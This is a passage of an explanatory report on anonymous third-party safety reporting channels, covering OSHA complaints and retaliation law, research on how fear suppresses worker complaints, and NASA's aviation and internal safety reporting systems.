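# Third-party channels for anonymous worker safety reports, from aviation to AI

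## Why workers keep quiet about hazards

Third-party reporting channels let workers report dangers at work to someone other than their employer or the regulator that enforces the rules. This intermediary passes on the content of a report without revealing who made it. Governments and companies have set up such channels since the 1970s. NASA collects reports from American pilots, commercial vendors run hotlines for the companies that pay them, and workers' organisations take complaints from farms and factories. Since 2024, outside groups have also offered help to AI company staff with safety concerns.

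Safety regulators depend heavily on what workers tell them. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could inspect fewer than 1 percent of the eight million workplaces it regulated in 2016 (Grittner and Johnson, 2020, *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*). A trade union estimated that inspectors in California would need more than 200 years to reach every job site (Los Angeles Times, 2025). If workers don't report a hazard, the regulator will probably not hear of it until someone gets hurt.

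In 1990 Anita Godsey worked for Hoy Shoe, a family firm that made sandals. She and two others ran a machine that moulded polyurethane into shoes, and she worried about the chemical spray used with it. She could raise it with the company, go to the government or say nothing. She first asked Robert Gebel, who ran the plant, whether the spray was safe and whether the operators should wear masks or gloves. In October she complained to OSHA. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted her story in *Reich v. Hoy Shoe Co* (1994), when it ruled on what happened next.

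### The direct complaint

Congress created that route in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* divides complaints into formal and non-formal. A formal complaint is a signed, written allegation by a current employee or an employee's representative that a violation or imminent danger exposes workers to harm. All other complaints are non-formal. These include phone calls, and also web forms unless the employee gives a name and ticks a box that serves as a signature.

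Signing a complaint gives a worker a stronger claim to an inspection. If OSHA finds reasonable grounds for a signed, formal complaint, it normally inspects the site, within five working days where the hazard is serious. A non-formal complaint can also lead to an inspection if it alleges a serious enough hazard. Otherwise OSHA contacts the employer, describes the allegation and asks for an answer within five working days. OSHA shares the answer with the complainant, who may dispute it, but an employee who wants to insist on an inspection must object in writing, with a signature. Someone who signed at the start also gets written reasons if OSHA decides not to inspect, and can ask for a review. In fiscal 2025, 6,664 of OSHA's 30,273 inspections, about 22 percent, were in response to complaints.

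On request, OSHA withholds the complainant's name and any other identifying information from the employer, whether or not the complaint is signed. Such a report is confidential, meaning the recipient knows who made it and promises not to tell. A report is anonymous when the recipient does not know either, as when a caller leaves no name. The law already lets a representative file for the worker, though the complaint still goes to the enforcing agency. Acceptable representatives listed in OSHA's manual include unions, lawyers, clergy, relatives and nonprofit groups.

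An employer may guess who complained to OSHA even if the agency withholds the name. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act* gives the example of a manager who learns of a complaint about missing protective equipment in the plant's welding area. The manager assumes, rightly or not, that the plant's only welder complained, and fires him the next day. This is re-identification, which means working out who made a report from its content or timing, or from the small number of people who could have known about the problem. An inspection makes re-identification easier because the employer learns from it that someone has complained.

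### The ban on retaliation

Firing the welder would be illegal. Section 11(c) of the Act forbids anyone to fire or otherwise discriminate against an employee for filing a safety complaint, testifying or using any other right under the Act. According to the Department of Labor's page *Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), Section 11(c)*, the worker has 30 days from the retaliation to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The Secretary investigates and is supposed to announce a decision within 90 days. If there was a violation, the Secretary sues the employer in federal court, which can order reinstatement and back pay.

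Workers cannot bring a retaliation suit themselves under Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act. *Stand Up Without Fear* (Tulli, Rosenthal and Rabinowitz, 2020), a legal guide for workers, calls this the provision's primary limitation. Section 11(c) was among the earliest whistleblower laws of its kind, and it lacks protections that Congress put into later ones, such as reinstatement while the case is pending. A claim therefore depends on whether a small government staff takes it up, and how fast. OSHA sued the manufacturer Zoltek in March 2021 over a dismissal in April 2019. A budget proposal for fiscal 2027, described on the legal news site JD Supra, would give the agency 76 full-time staff for retaliation claims under the Act.

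Most retaliation claims filed with OSHA failed in fiscal 2012, and later figures are harder to find. ISHN's *OSHA whistleblower claims* (2013) reported that OSHA dismissed 1,665 complaints that year, while 405 ended in a settlement and workers withdrew 565. Those totals cover all 22 whistleblower laws that OSHA then enforced, so the rate for section 11(c) alone may differ, and some of the dismissed claims no doubt lacked merit. Still, workers deciding whether to report a hazard would be unwise to count on getting their jobs back if they are fired.

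### What the worker weighs

The choice comes down to a comparison. On one side is the chance *p* that a report gets the hazard fixed, times *V*, what the fix is worth to the worker. On the other is the chance *q* that the employer identifies the reporter, times the chance *r* of retaliation after that, times the loss *L* that retaliation would cause. Reporting pays when

*p* × *V* > *q* × *r* × *L*

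Few people weigh the benefits of reporting a hazard against the risks, and some report out of duty even when the risks to them are greater. The comparison is useful because it separates the factors that a law or an institution might change.

In an example with invented numbers, a worker would pay $5,000 to be rid of some fumes and thinks a complaint to the regulator has a 40 percent chance of ending them, so her expected benefit from complaining is $2,000. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her employer would identify her and, if it did, a 30 percent chance that it would fire her. She estimates that losing the job would cost her $30,000, so her expected loss is 0.5 × 0.3 × $30,000, or $4,500. She keeps quiet because the expected loss is larger than the expected benefit.

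Suppose an intermediary de-identifies the report by removing names and telling details before passing it on. The worker's chance of being identified drops to 10 percent and the expected loss to $900. But a vaguer report is harder to act on.

| Route | Chance of a fix | Expected benefit | Chance of identification | Expected loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct complaint | 40% | $2,000 | 50% | $4,500 | Silence |
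| Intermediary, most detail kept | 30% | $1,500 | 10% | $900 | Report |
| Intermediary, little detail kept | 15% | $750 | 10% | $900 | Silence |

With these numbers, the intermediary is worth using if the chance of a fix is above 18 percent. Below that, the worker is safer than before but still has no reason to report.

An intermediary mainly lowers *q*. It can raise or lower *p*; a respected intermediary, for example, may get more attention than a lone employee would. It lowers *r* only if the employer or regulator has agreed not to punish people who use it, and it does not change *L*. Section 11(c) lowers *r* by deterring retaliation and *L* by compensating workers for some of the loss. To make the direct complaint in the example worthwhile, the law would have to reduce *r* × *L* from $9,000 to below $4,000.

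Another problem, which hiding names does not solve, is that whoever complains takes all of the risk while coworkers share the benefit. If ten people breathe the same fumes and the fix is worth $50,000 to them together, a complaint has an expected benefit of $20,000, far more than the $4,500 that the person complaining risks. Grittner and Johnson, following earlier work by David Weil and Amanda Pyles, give this as one reason why workers complain too little, and why unions, which can act for everyone at once, make a difference.

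### Evidence that fear suppresses complaints

Workers rarely complain to the government, at least over pay. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, surveyed American retail and food service workers and found that 38 percent had experienced labour standards violations. Of those, 26.5 percent complained to anyone, mostly to management, and 1.4 percent went to a state or federal agency. The survey links the silence to worries about retaliation. However, workers may weigh a wage violation differently from a hazard, and a one-time survey cannot show how complaints would change if those worries grew.

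In July 2005, immigration agents posing as OSHA officials called construction workers at an air force base in Goldsboro, North Carolina, to a compulsory safety meeting and arrested the undocumented workers who came. Safety complaints then fell in the state's workplaces with many Hispanic workers and stayed about level elsewhere. For a better test than one raid in one state, the economists Grittner and Johnson used Secure Communities, a federal programme that sent the fingerprints of anyone booked into a local jail to the immigration authorities. Counties joined at different times between October 2008 and January 2013 because officials lacked the scanners and staff to start everywhere at once.

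Because counties joined at different times, Grittner and Johnson could compare counties, industries and years. They tested whether complaints fell further, after a county joined, in its industries with many Hispanic workers than in those with few. They used data on agriculture, construction and manufacturing from 2003 to 2016. They counted OSHA inspections that followed a complaint as a stand-in for complaints, and inspections that followed a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers as a stand-in for serious injuries.

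Complaints fell by an extra 9 percent in the fifth of county-industries with the highest Hispanic shares, and by an extra 14 percent when the analysis left out smaller county-industries, where estimates of the Hispanic share are noisier. Extrapolating to an entirely Hispanic workforce, which no county-industry had, gives a fall of about 18 percent in the broad sample and 30 percent in the narrower one.

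Serious injuries rose as complaints fell, which suggests that work had not become safer. Relative to workplaces with no Hispanic workers, injuries at an all-Hispanic workplace rose by 16 percent in the broad sample and 30 percent in the narrower one. For the top fifth of workplaces by Hispanic share, the figures were 4 and 7 percent. Part of that gap reflects a fall in injuries at workplaces with no Hispanic workers, possibly because the programme also reduced employment in risky trades. The net rise for an all-Hispanic workforce in the broad sample was 11 percent and only marginally significant.

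The authors also found more safety violations at the affected workplaces, which fits their explanation that employers spent less on safety once they expected fewer complaints. That probably isn't the only reason. Frightened workers may also have stopped claiming compensation for injuries, which would have made accidents cheaper for employers even without OSHA. *Immigration Enforcement and Public Safety*, a study of crime under the same programme, found a similar pattern. Hispanic victims became less likely to go to the police, and more Hispanic people became victims.

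In the 2020 draft, the effects on complaints and injuries disappeared entirely at unionised workplaces. Worksafe's *Immigration Enforcement Undermines Worker Health and Safety* (2025), an advocacy group's summary of the later version, describes union members as "largely shielded". Grittner and Johnson attribute this to unions letting their members complain to OSHA anonymously. If they are right, the unions acted much like an intermediary, and this result is the closest the study comes to testing one. But unions also bargain over safety and defend members whom the employer tries to punish, so the result cannot show how much anonymity would achieve alone.

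These workers feared the government at least as much as the employer, and a promise to keep their names from the employer doesn't protect them from the government. Employers can also use immigration enforcement to retaliate. ISHN's *Worker reports serious injury, employer gets him arrested by ICE* describes a case in which OSHA investigators concluded that an employer had retaliated against an injured worker by helping to arrange his immigration arrest. A 2011 agreement generally kept immigration agents away from workplaces under investigation by the Labor Department, but the department has since ended it, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Paul DeCamp Quoted in KQED*.

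Legal protection seems to help where workers can use it. Starting in the late 1970s, many US states barred employers from firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming injury compensation. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) attributes 14 percent of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the spread of that rule. For immigrant workers, *Deterring Worker Complaints Worsens Workplace Safety* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021) recommends guarantees that a complaint will not trigger an immigration inquiry, and ways to complain that are truly anonymous and hidden from the employer.

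### What anonymity costs the reporter

Anonymity has drawbacks for the person it protects. OSHA's telephone questionnaire runs to 19 questions, on matters such as how often the exposure happens, which shift it affects and whether anyone has tried to fix it. When a caller leaves something out and no number, nobody can ring back to ask. The caller may never learn what the employer answered and so cannot contest it. An unnamed person also gets no credit for the warning, and no reward if the scheme pays one. A confidential report avoids most of this, but the worker then has to trust the recipient, and somewhere there is a record with a name in it. (Whether investigators confirm anonymous reports as often as signed ones is a separate matter, on which company hotlines supply the data.)

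Tulli and colleagues list four things that a retaliation claim must establish, including that the employer knew about the worker's protected activity. Staying anonymous therefore makes it harder for a worker to prove that a later dismissal was a punishment.

An OSHA inspector visited Hoy Shoe on November 5, 1990, and told the company's president, William Gebel, that an employee had complained. Gebel asked for the name so that he could "take care of the problem", but the inspector refused. Gebel said he thought it was a woman who had raised similar complaints before, and the inspector noted that he thought Gebel would harass the complainant if he knew who it was. Within days, Gebel's son Robert dismissed an employee named Godsey for lateness, telling her she was crazy if she thought his father didn't know what went on in the factory. Other employees had attendance records as bad or worse,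 and the company had never before disciplined anyone under its attendance policy.

The Secretary of Labor sued, but the trial court threw the case out. The court said the Secretary had to show that the Gebels knew who had complained, and that the evidence showed at most that Godsey was one of several people they might have suspected. The appeals court reversed. The judges reasoned that employers act on what they believe as well as what they know, and that it would be strange to protect a worker whose boss was certain but not one whose boss had guessed. They cited an earlier case in which a company could not tell which of three employees had gone to OSHA, so it fired all three. The court in that case held that the company had broken the law by firing each of them.

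The Eighth Circuit sent the case back without finding that Hoy Shoe had retaliated, because whether the Gebels really fired Godsey for lateness was a question for trial. The court's rulings bind only the federal courts in its region, but OSHA's guide for investigators contains the same rule on mistaken or unproven suspicion, and a federal court in Pennsylvania relied on the Eighth Circuit opinion in 2017.

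An employer's suspicion is enough, but someone still has to prove that the employer suspected the worker. Godsey's side had an inspector's notes, a careless remark and a set of attendance records. A worker who reports through an intermediary may have none of these, because no inspector was there to see the boss's reaction. It may also be unclear whether the report counts as protected activity. OSHA's guide lists complaints to management and to government agencies, talks with union officials and statements to the news media. The list is open-ended but does not include private hotlines.

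### Learning and enforcement

How much an intermediary can hide depends on what the channel is for. OSHA's complaint system is for enforcement and aims at a citation against a particular employer, so a complaint has to identify the site and describe the hazard closely enough for an inspector to find it. The employer can use the same details to narrow down who complained.

A channel for learning gathers accounts from many workplaces, often of near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), and looks for patterns in them. An analyst can remove the employer, date and place and still have something worth publishing. People can also use it to report their own mistakes, which few would admit to an inspector. But no one comes out the following week to deal with the hazard that prompted the report. In the sum above, *q* falls a long way, but so does *p* for the reporter's own workplace,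 and most of the benefit goes to strangers. Such a channel may suit reports of a confusing procedure that a whole industry follows, but it is a poor fit for three people at a moulding machine who want to know whether they should be wearing masks.

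## Aviation from 1974: pilots report to NASA instead of the regulator

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA, often ones they caused themselves, so that others can learn from them. NASA removes the names and passes the important information to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can suspend a pilot's licence. The two agencies set up this system after a crash in December 1974 that resembled an accident another airline had narrowly avoided.

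### The near miss in October

On December 1, 1974, high crosswinds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 diverted to Dulles, in Virginia. When the Boeing 727 was about 44 miles out, a controller cleared it for its approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, which was safe only past a navigation point called Round Hill. On the way down, he noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a route leading to Round Hill. He discussed it with the crew and decided that it did not apply because they were not on that route. The plane hit Mount Weather at about 1,670 feet, 25 nautical miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

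*Aircraft Accident Report* (1975), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, names the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause and traces it to unclear procedures. The crew believed a controller would not clear them for an approach while high ground lay in the way, but the controller expected them to follow the chart. About half an hour before the crash, another pilot had received a similar clearance, asked for the minimum altitude and landed safely with help from radar.

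Six weeks earlier, a crew from a different airline had made the same mistake on the same approach. They descended to 1,800 feet before Round Hill, missed the mountain, landed, and realised the error only when they checked the chart afterwards. They told their employer, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies as United. The airline had started a reporting programme that January. Its pilots could report an incident without naming themselves or their colleagues, and the company promised not to punish anyone for what it learned.

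The airline followed up the report by contacting the FAA's staff in the Dulles tower. It understood from them that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. It also showed the chart to several of its own pilots, who all read it correctly. The airline decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA. It sent its own crews a notice reminding them that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own, but TWA's crews did not get it.

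The promise of anonymity had led a crew to admit a mistake that might otherwise have gone unreported. But there was no channel for passing the warning from one airline to the others. The FAA had no formal system for reporting unsafe procedures around airports, and witnesses told the NTSB's hearing that people did not report them to the FAA or the airlines because they feared punishment. The witnesses asked for a system that would give immunity to people who made reports.

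Better reporting might still not have prevented the crash of Flight 514. The Air Force and TWA itself had already told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". The FAA knew about the problem for several years but did not resolve it, and the NTSB listed this failure among the contributing causes.

### The programme pilots did not trust

The FAA launched its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it, even though its terms were generous. If someone reported an incident in time, the FAA would waive discipline for that person and everyone else involved, unless there was a crime, an accident, reckless flying, wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

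Part of the reason was an earlier FAA study of near collisions in the air. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law journal's history of the scheme, people in aviation had supplied the data for what they thought was a joint effort, but came to believe that the FAA had manipulated some of it and left out the rest. William Reynard, a lawyer who directed NASA's system from 1980 to 1996, wrote more generally in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that pilots hesitate to describe their own errors to a body that can punish them, and the FAA was still such a body despite its promise.

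The FAA asked NASA to collect the reports. NASA had no power over anyone's licence, and its scientists at the Ames Research Center in California were already studying human error in flying and wanted the data. The FAA then approached organisations representing pilots, controllers and aircraft owners. They agreed to recommend the scheme to their members after winning two changes, which kept airline names and the make and model of aircraft out of the database. Aircraft models were restored to the database in 1995. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976.

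Eisenbraun says reports rose about tenfold and takes this as apparent confirmation that immunity matters. But the FAA had already offered immunity on much the same terms in 1975. What changed in 1976 was that NASA received the reports instead of the FAA, and that pilots' and controllers' own organisations told them to use the system. The rise is good evidence that a waiver from a distrusted regulator achieves little by itself, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from NASA's involvement and how much from the endorsements.

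### One report, from the envelope to the database

On a moonless night in the late 1970s, a controller cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas to descend to 3,500 feet, then gave him a new heading. The pilot began to worry about the mountains. He asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before someone told him it was 4,800 feet. After landing, he learned that he had been responsible for keeping clear of the ground even while a controller was steering him, and he sent a report to NASA.

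A report like his went first to a NASA reviewer, usually a lawyer with a background in aviation. The reviewer looked for crimes and accidents, which the system does not protect. If a report described a crime, such as smuggling or sabotage, NASA sent it to the Department of Justice. If it described an accident, meaning roughly an event with deaths, serious injuries or substantial damage, NASA sent it to the NTSB. In both cases NASA left the reporter's name on the report and told the reporter so. Reynard's justification is that withholding such information would have put the staff above the law. The same exclusions apply today, so the system still covers near misses but not accidents.

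The reviewer did not look for breaches of the flying rules. The report then went to an analyst with long experience of air traffic control, airline flying or private flying. The form still had its identification strip, a detachable section with the reporter's name and telephone number, so the analyst could call the reporter about anything unclear. In 1979 analysts wanted to make these callbacks for about 16 percent of reports, and they reached about 70 percent of the people they tried.

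When the analyst had no more questions, NASA stamped the identification strip with the date and posted it back to the reporter, keeping no copy. It aimed to do this within 72 hours of receiving the report. The envelope also held a letter of thanks, blank forms for next time and an issue of *Callback*, NASA's monthly newsletter of lessons from other people's reports. Reynard thought the reply mattered a good deal, since few things are as frustrating as volunteering information to a government that asked for it and hearing nothing.

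The removable strip with the reporter's name on it avoids most of the problems of anonymous complaints to OSHA. A report to NASA is confidential for a few days, while the name is attached and the analyst can ask questions. After that it is anonymous, and NASA has no name on file to leak.

The analyst then replaced the names of people and companies, and any aircraft numbers, with general terms, and coded what had made the incident possible and what had stopped it from becoming an accident. NASA's mandate forbids analysts from contacting anyone else to check the story. A second analyst reviewed the result, typists entered it in the database, and NASA destroyed the original after 45 days.

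If a report described an urgent hazard, NASA also sent an alert to whoever could deal with it. In the early years it did this only if the report was credible, the danger was not due to someone's negligence, and a workable fix existed. The Las Vegas pilot's report was the second to describe controllers steering aircraft towards high ground at 3,500 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

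Most of this is still in place, though people can now report online and airlines can forward copies of reports from their internal programmes. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They sort the reports into broad categories and group those about the same event, but choose only some for full analysis and publication.

### Who reads the names

Most of the people who do this work are contractors rather than NASA employees. NASA decided early on to hire a contractor and, after a competition, chose the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation with laboratories in Columbus, Ohio. Battelle opened an office next to Ames. By the mid-1990s it did most of the processing and the database research, using its own search software.

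Booz Allen Hamilton, a large consulting firm, now runs the reporting system for NASA. It won the contract in December 2004 for about $9.1 million, according to NASA's award notice, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and Related Systems* (2004). Booz Allen Hamilton (2016) announced a five-year renewal at $33.9 million. The present contract, which NASA announced in January 2024, also covers a sister scheme for railways and could be worth about $38.4 million and run until April 2029. In February 2026 NASA raised the contract's ceiling without inviting other bids, according to the notice *ASRS and Related Reporting Systems* (2026).

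The FAA pays for the system, NASA manages it, and a private company's staff read the names on the reports. Pilots seem to accept this arrangement, though in principle a contractor's employee could leak a name as easily as a civil servant could. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), its circular on the current rules, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. Funding is a weaker point, and some pilots worried about cuts in 2025, when the government asked for public comments on the system. Wiles reported in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that officials told the pilots' association AOPA the review was routine.

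### Use immunity and the waiver of discipline

If a pilot climbs through her assigned altitude by mistake, how the system protects her depends on whether the FAA learns of it from her own report or from a controller who saw the climb on radar.

Use immunity covers her report. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for it, and NASA promises not to hand over anything that could identify her. Since 1979 a federal regulation has also barred the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action, except when the report concerns a crime or an accident. If nobody else noticed the climb, she needs no other protection from the FAA.

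It does not help if the radar record is enough to prove the violation. For that she needs the waiver of discipline. The FAA may still investigate and formally find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The incident did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not show that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
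- The FAA has not found her in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when she became aware of it or should have.

The stamped strip is the pilot's proof that she filed a report. The filing deadline used to run only from the violation itself, but a 2011 revision of the circular changed the wording. The law firm Shackelford thought that mechanics in particular might benefit, presumably because a mechanic can make a mistake in the hangar and hear about it weeks later. A pilot who uses the waiver still has a violation on her record, so she can't count on the waiver again for five years. Air traffic controllers come under a separate FAA programme.

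The waiver lowers *r*, the chance that a worker is punished once identified, by making punishment from the regulator less likely. It also gives her a private reward for reporting, which a complaint to OSHA does not. If the pilot suspects that a controller saw her climb, she is better off filing than keeping quiet, even if she does not care whether anyone learns from her report.

### The dispute of 1979

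The waiver was once much wider. Under the 1976 rules, a single report protected everyone involved in the incident. When building a case, the FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported the incident. If someone had, or if the FAA forgot to ask, it had to drop the case.

In March 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish the waiver and keep only the secrecy. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he told an aviation club. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and the waiver had prevented another 116, about a quarter of the total. At least one airline was handing its pilots blank forms and telling them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also thought the FAA would lose little if the reports stopped,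 because his regional directors had told him the reports contained nothing useful that the FAA did not already know.

Closer checks cast doubt on his figures. John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, calculated that about 28 percent of the lost cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time. In another 40 percent, he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. The system's managers reviewed about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. The waiver did not apply in 21 of those because the act was deliberate or otherwise excluded, and the FAA's staff had apparently dropped these cases without knowing the rules.

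Defenders of the waiver could also point to a near-miss reporting scheme that the FAA ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the scheme closed because it received too few reports to be useful. Some critics also suspected Bond's motives. The FAA runs air traffic control as well as policing pilots, so many of the reports to NASA were about the FAA's own work, and NASA had recently published findings that contradicted the FAA's projections of near collisions.

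Legal protection encourages people to report only if they understand it. Bond never proposed to let the FAA see the reports, but many pilots thought he had. John O'Donnell, the president of the Air Line Pilots Association, warned that nobody would describe an incident in detail and "then have the FAA build a case against him". Burton had predicted this confusion, and asked whether the FAA could safely rely on the average pilot, who already distrusted the agency, to understand the difference.

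After a hearing in April, Bond agreed to a compromise. From July 1, 1979, the waiver covered only the person who filed the report, and that person had to prove having filed it. The FAA could still finish its investigation and record a violation. A pilot with a violation since the programme began in 1975 could not use the waiver. The milder five-year condition came later. The promise not to use reports as evidence became a regulation.

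The system continued after the waiver was narrowed, and reports rose from about 5,500 a year before the change to 106,087 in 2023. Reynard believed that the broad waiver would have led to the whole programme being closed, because the FAA would not have tolerated it for long. He also thought a similar scheme could conceivably start without any waiver, but not without use immunity. The long record is consistent with his view, but the growth in reports is weak evidence for it. Since 1979 each crew member has had to file a separate report to claim the waiver, and Eisenbraun expected at the time that this would produce more reports about the same incidents.

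### What the reports have changed

By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's anniversary newsletter issue, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA says the system usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although the same issue shows 8,846 for February 2026. It received 2,568 in March 1996, according to NASA's *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons* (1996).

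Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the February reports, other civilian pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, controllers 266 and mechanics 260. Controllers wrote 3 percent of the reports, down from almost half in the late 1970s. The drop is probably related to the programme that the FAA now runs for them.

Alerts have not kept pace with reports. The table uses figures from an early summary of the programme, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, and from Reynard and NASA.

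| Period | Reports | Alerts | Reports per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months, 1976 | 1,464 | 130 | 11 |
| 1976 to about 1995 | 297,000 | 1,681 | 177 |
| 1976 to 2023 | 2,068,784 | 7,436 | 278 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 | 36 | 246 |

This may have several causes. Crew members file separately about the same event, airlines forward copies in bulk, and some people file mainly to get the stamp. The first analysts may also have found a backlog of old hazards that nobody had written down.

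The best-documented results are modest. In 2023 NASA passed on a report about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport replied that it would repaint and enlarge an X on closed pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. After another alert, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and promised a correction by October. Alerts in 1979 led to the resurfacing of a runway that was dangerously slippery when wet. In cases like these, the body that made the change replied to the alert, so it is fairly clear that a report led to the change.

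NASA also credits the system with contributing to much bigger changes. These include crew resource management, which trains crews to question each other and share decisions, and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary talk and tasks during critical parts of a flight. The system may well have helped, since reports full of admitted errors would be useful for designing such rules. But other people and other evidence contributed too, and NASA claims only "considerable" input to the 1981 rule.

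Nobody can tell from the accident record how much the reporting system has achieved, because after Flight 514 the FAA also required airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when the ground is too close. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* calls this the most significant change to follow the crash, and credits the device and its successor with helping to cut crashes of this type from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. Reynard admitted that nobody can document an accident that did not happen, but he thought it reasonable to say that the reporting system had saved lives.

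### Unverified reports

The reports cannot be used to work out how often something goes wrong, because people choose whether to send one. Their choice depends on whether they have heard of the system, how serious the incident seemed and whether they fear a penalty. The number of reports also varies with the amount of flying. It fell 39 percent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. In its notes for users of the database, the FAA warns that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, as flight recorders show. It advises against using the reports to establish distributions or trends, and recommends them for spotting hazards that deserve a closer look. The system's founders, however, regarded the detection of trends as one of its greatest strengths.

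NASA does not dispute any of this. Its page *ASRS Database Online* tells users that NASA does not verify reports, cannot confirm their details, and leaves investigation to the authorities it informs. Reynard defended the system by arguing that others already existed to count incidents. He said accident investigators can usually establish what happened but struggle to establish why, because the pilots are often dead and survivors may be afraid of being sued. Someone who has survived a near miss, he argued, can explain what they were thinking. More than 70 percent of the reports he had seen contained an admission of human error.

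The rules give a pilot little reason to shade the truth in her report. The FAA never sees her account with her name on it, and her strip gives her the same protection whether the story makes her look careful or foolish. The FAA's notes raise the possibility that reports written to avoid a penalty will flatter their authors, but describe this as becoming less common.

### Alerts without orders

According to NASA's own briefing, the system has "no direct authority" to correct safety problems and relies on the cooperation of others. In the first three months, NASA sent out 130 alert bulletins and had received responses to 108 by the time it reported on them, though a response can fall well short of fixing the hazard.

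NASA relies instead on its reputation. Its staff discuss alerts with the FAA in a monthly teleconference, and Reynard described people coming to the system for data when a safety improvement was close to acceptance and needed a little more support. He thought the material was persuasive because it came from a source with no stake in the outcome. That may be enough to fix a faded marking or a wrong chart. Flight 514 is a discouraging example for problems the regulator does not want to deal with, because an airline and the Air Force had both warned the FAA about the wording of the clearance and the FAA had not changed it.

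### The airline is not bound

The FAA's immunity binds only the FAA. Nothing in the circular stops an airline from disciplining or dismissing a pilot over an incident she reported to NASA. The circular mentions employers only in passing, when it lists whether the employer has already acted among the factors the FAA considers in choosing a penalty.

The pilot has to rely on NASA's secrecy for protection against her employer. NASA does not tell the airline that she reported, and the published version leaves out her name and the company's. But the airline may hear about the incident from someone else, and then her strip does not protect her from the chief pilot. Colleagues might also recognise her from a published account of an unusual event, particularly at a charter company with three pilots.

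This gap has mattered less in aviation than it would in many industries. The FAA was the body pilots distrusted in 1975. It can take away the licence they need to work for any airline, and its promise removes that threat. Railway workers had more to fear from their own companies, and the railway scheme had to deal with that.

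## Space, nuclear power and oil from 1986: an outside body hears one employer's staff

NASA's aviation scheme can leave out an airline's name because its reports come from a whole industry. But when a channel serves a single employer, everyone who reads a report knows which organisation it concerns, and often which building. Someone has to inspect the hazard, and the people with the authority to fix it may be the managers the worker is complaining about. The employer also usually pays the intermediary.

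Three organisations put an outside body between their American staff and management after serious failures. NASA hired a contractor to hide the names of staff who reported concerns. The owner of the Millstone nuclear plant hired consultants on its regulator's orders, and BP hired a retired judge under pressure from Congress.

### NASA as the employer

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission recommended changes before NASA flew again, and in 1987 the agency set up the NASA Safety Reporting System for its own workforce. The system covered the shuttle at first and later all of the agency's work. Pilots had trusted NASA because it had no power over them, but it did have power over its own staff.

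NASA encourages people to try local channels first, though they can skip them. It recommends the system to anyone who has reported a hazard and seen nothing happen, who is unhappy with the response, or who fears reprisal. People can mail a form to a post office box in Cleveland or file online from inside NASA's network. NASA says it could not guarantee anonymity for reports made by phone, by email or in person, so the system does not accept them.

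An independent contractor opens the reports. According to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed in January 2026 to renew the form's official approval, two firms, Banner Quality Management of Texas and ARES Corporation of Virginia, do this work. The contractor removes anything that identifies the reporter, types up the rest and alerts NASA's programme manager within 24 hours. Nobody at NASA sees the original. If the reporter left contact details, the contractor can ask follow-up questions, and then returns the part of the form with those details or deletes them. The removable strip on the aviation form works in much the same way.

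NASA has to act on the reports it receives, whereas the aviation scheme can only send alerts. The programme manager takes the transcript to senior safety officials at headquarters, who agree on a plan and assign an investigator. If the report accuses managers of ignoring a hazard, the investigation takes place at least one level above them. The case stays open until NASA has completed the agreed fixes.

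The protection does not cover reports alleging fraud, waste or a crime, which the system sends to NASA's inspector general with the reporter's name on them. A technician who reports faked inspection records could therefore lose anonymity over the kind of problem that is most dangerous to raise locally. NASA also warns that its computers are monitored and that online reports leave a trail outside the reporting system's control.

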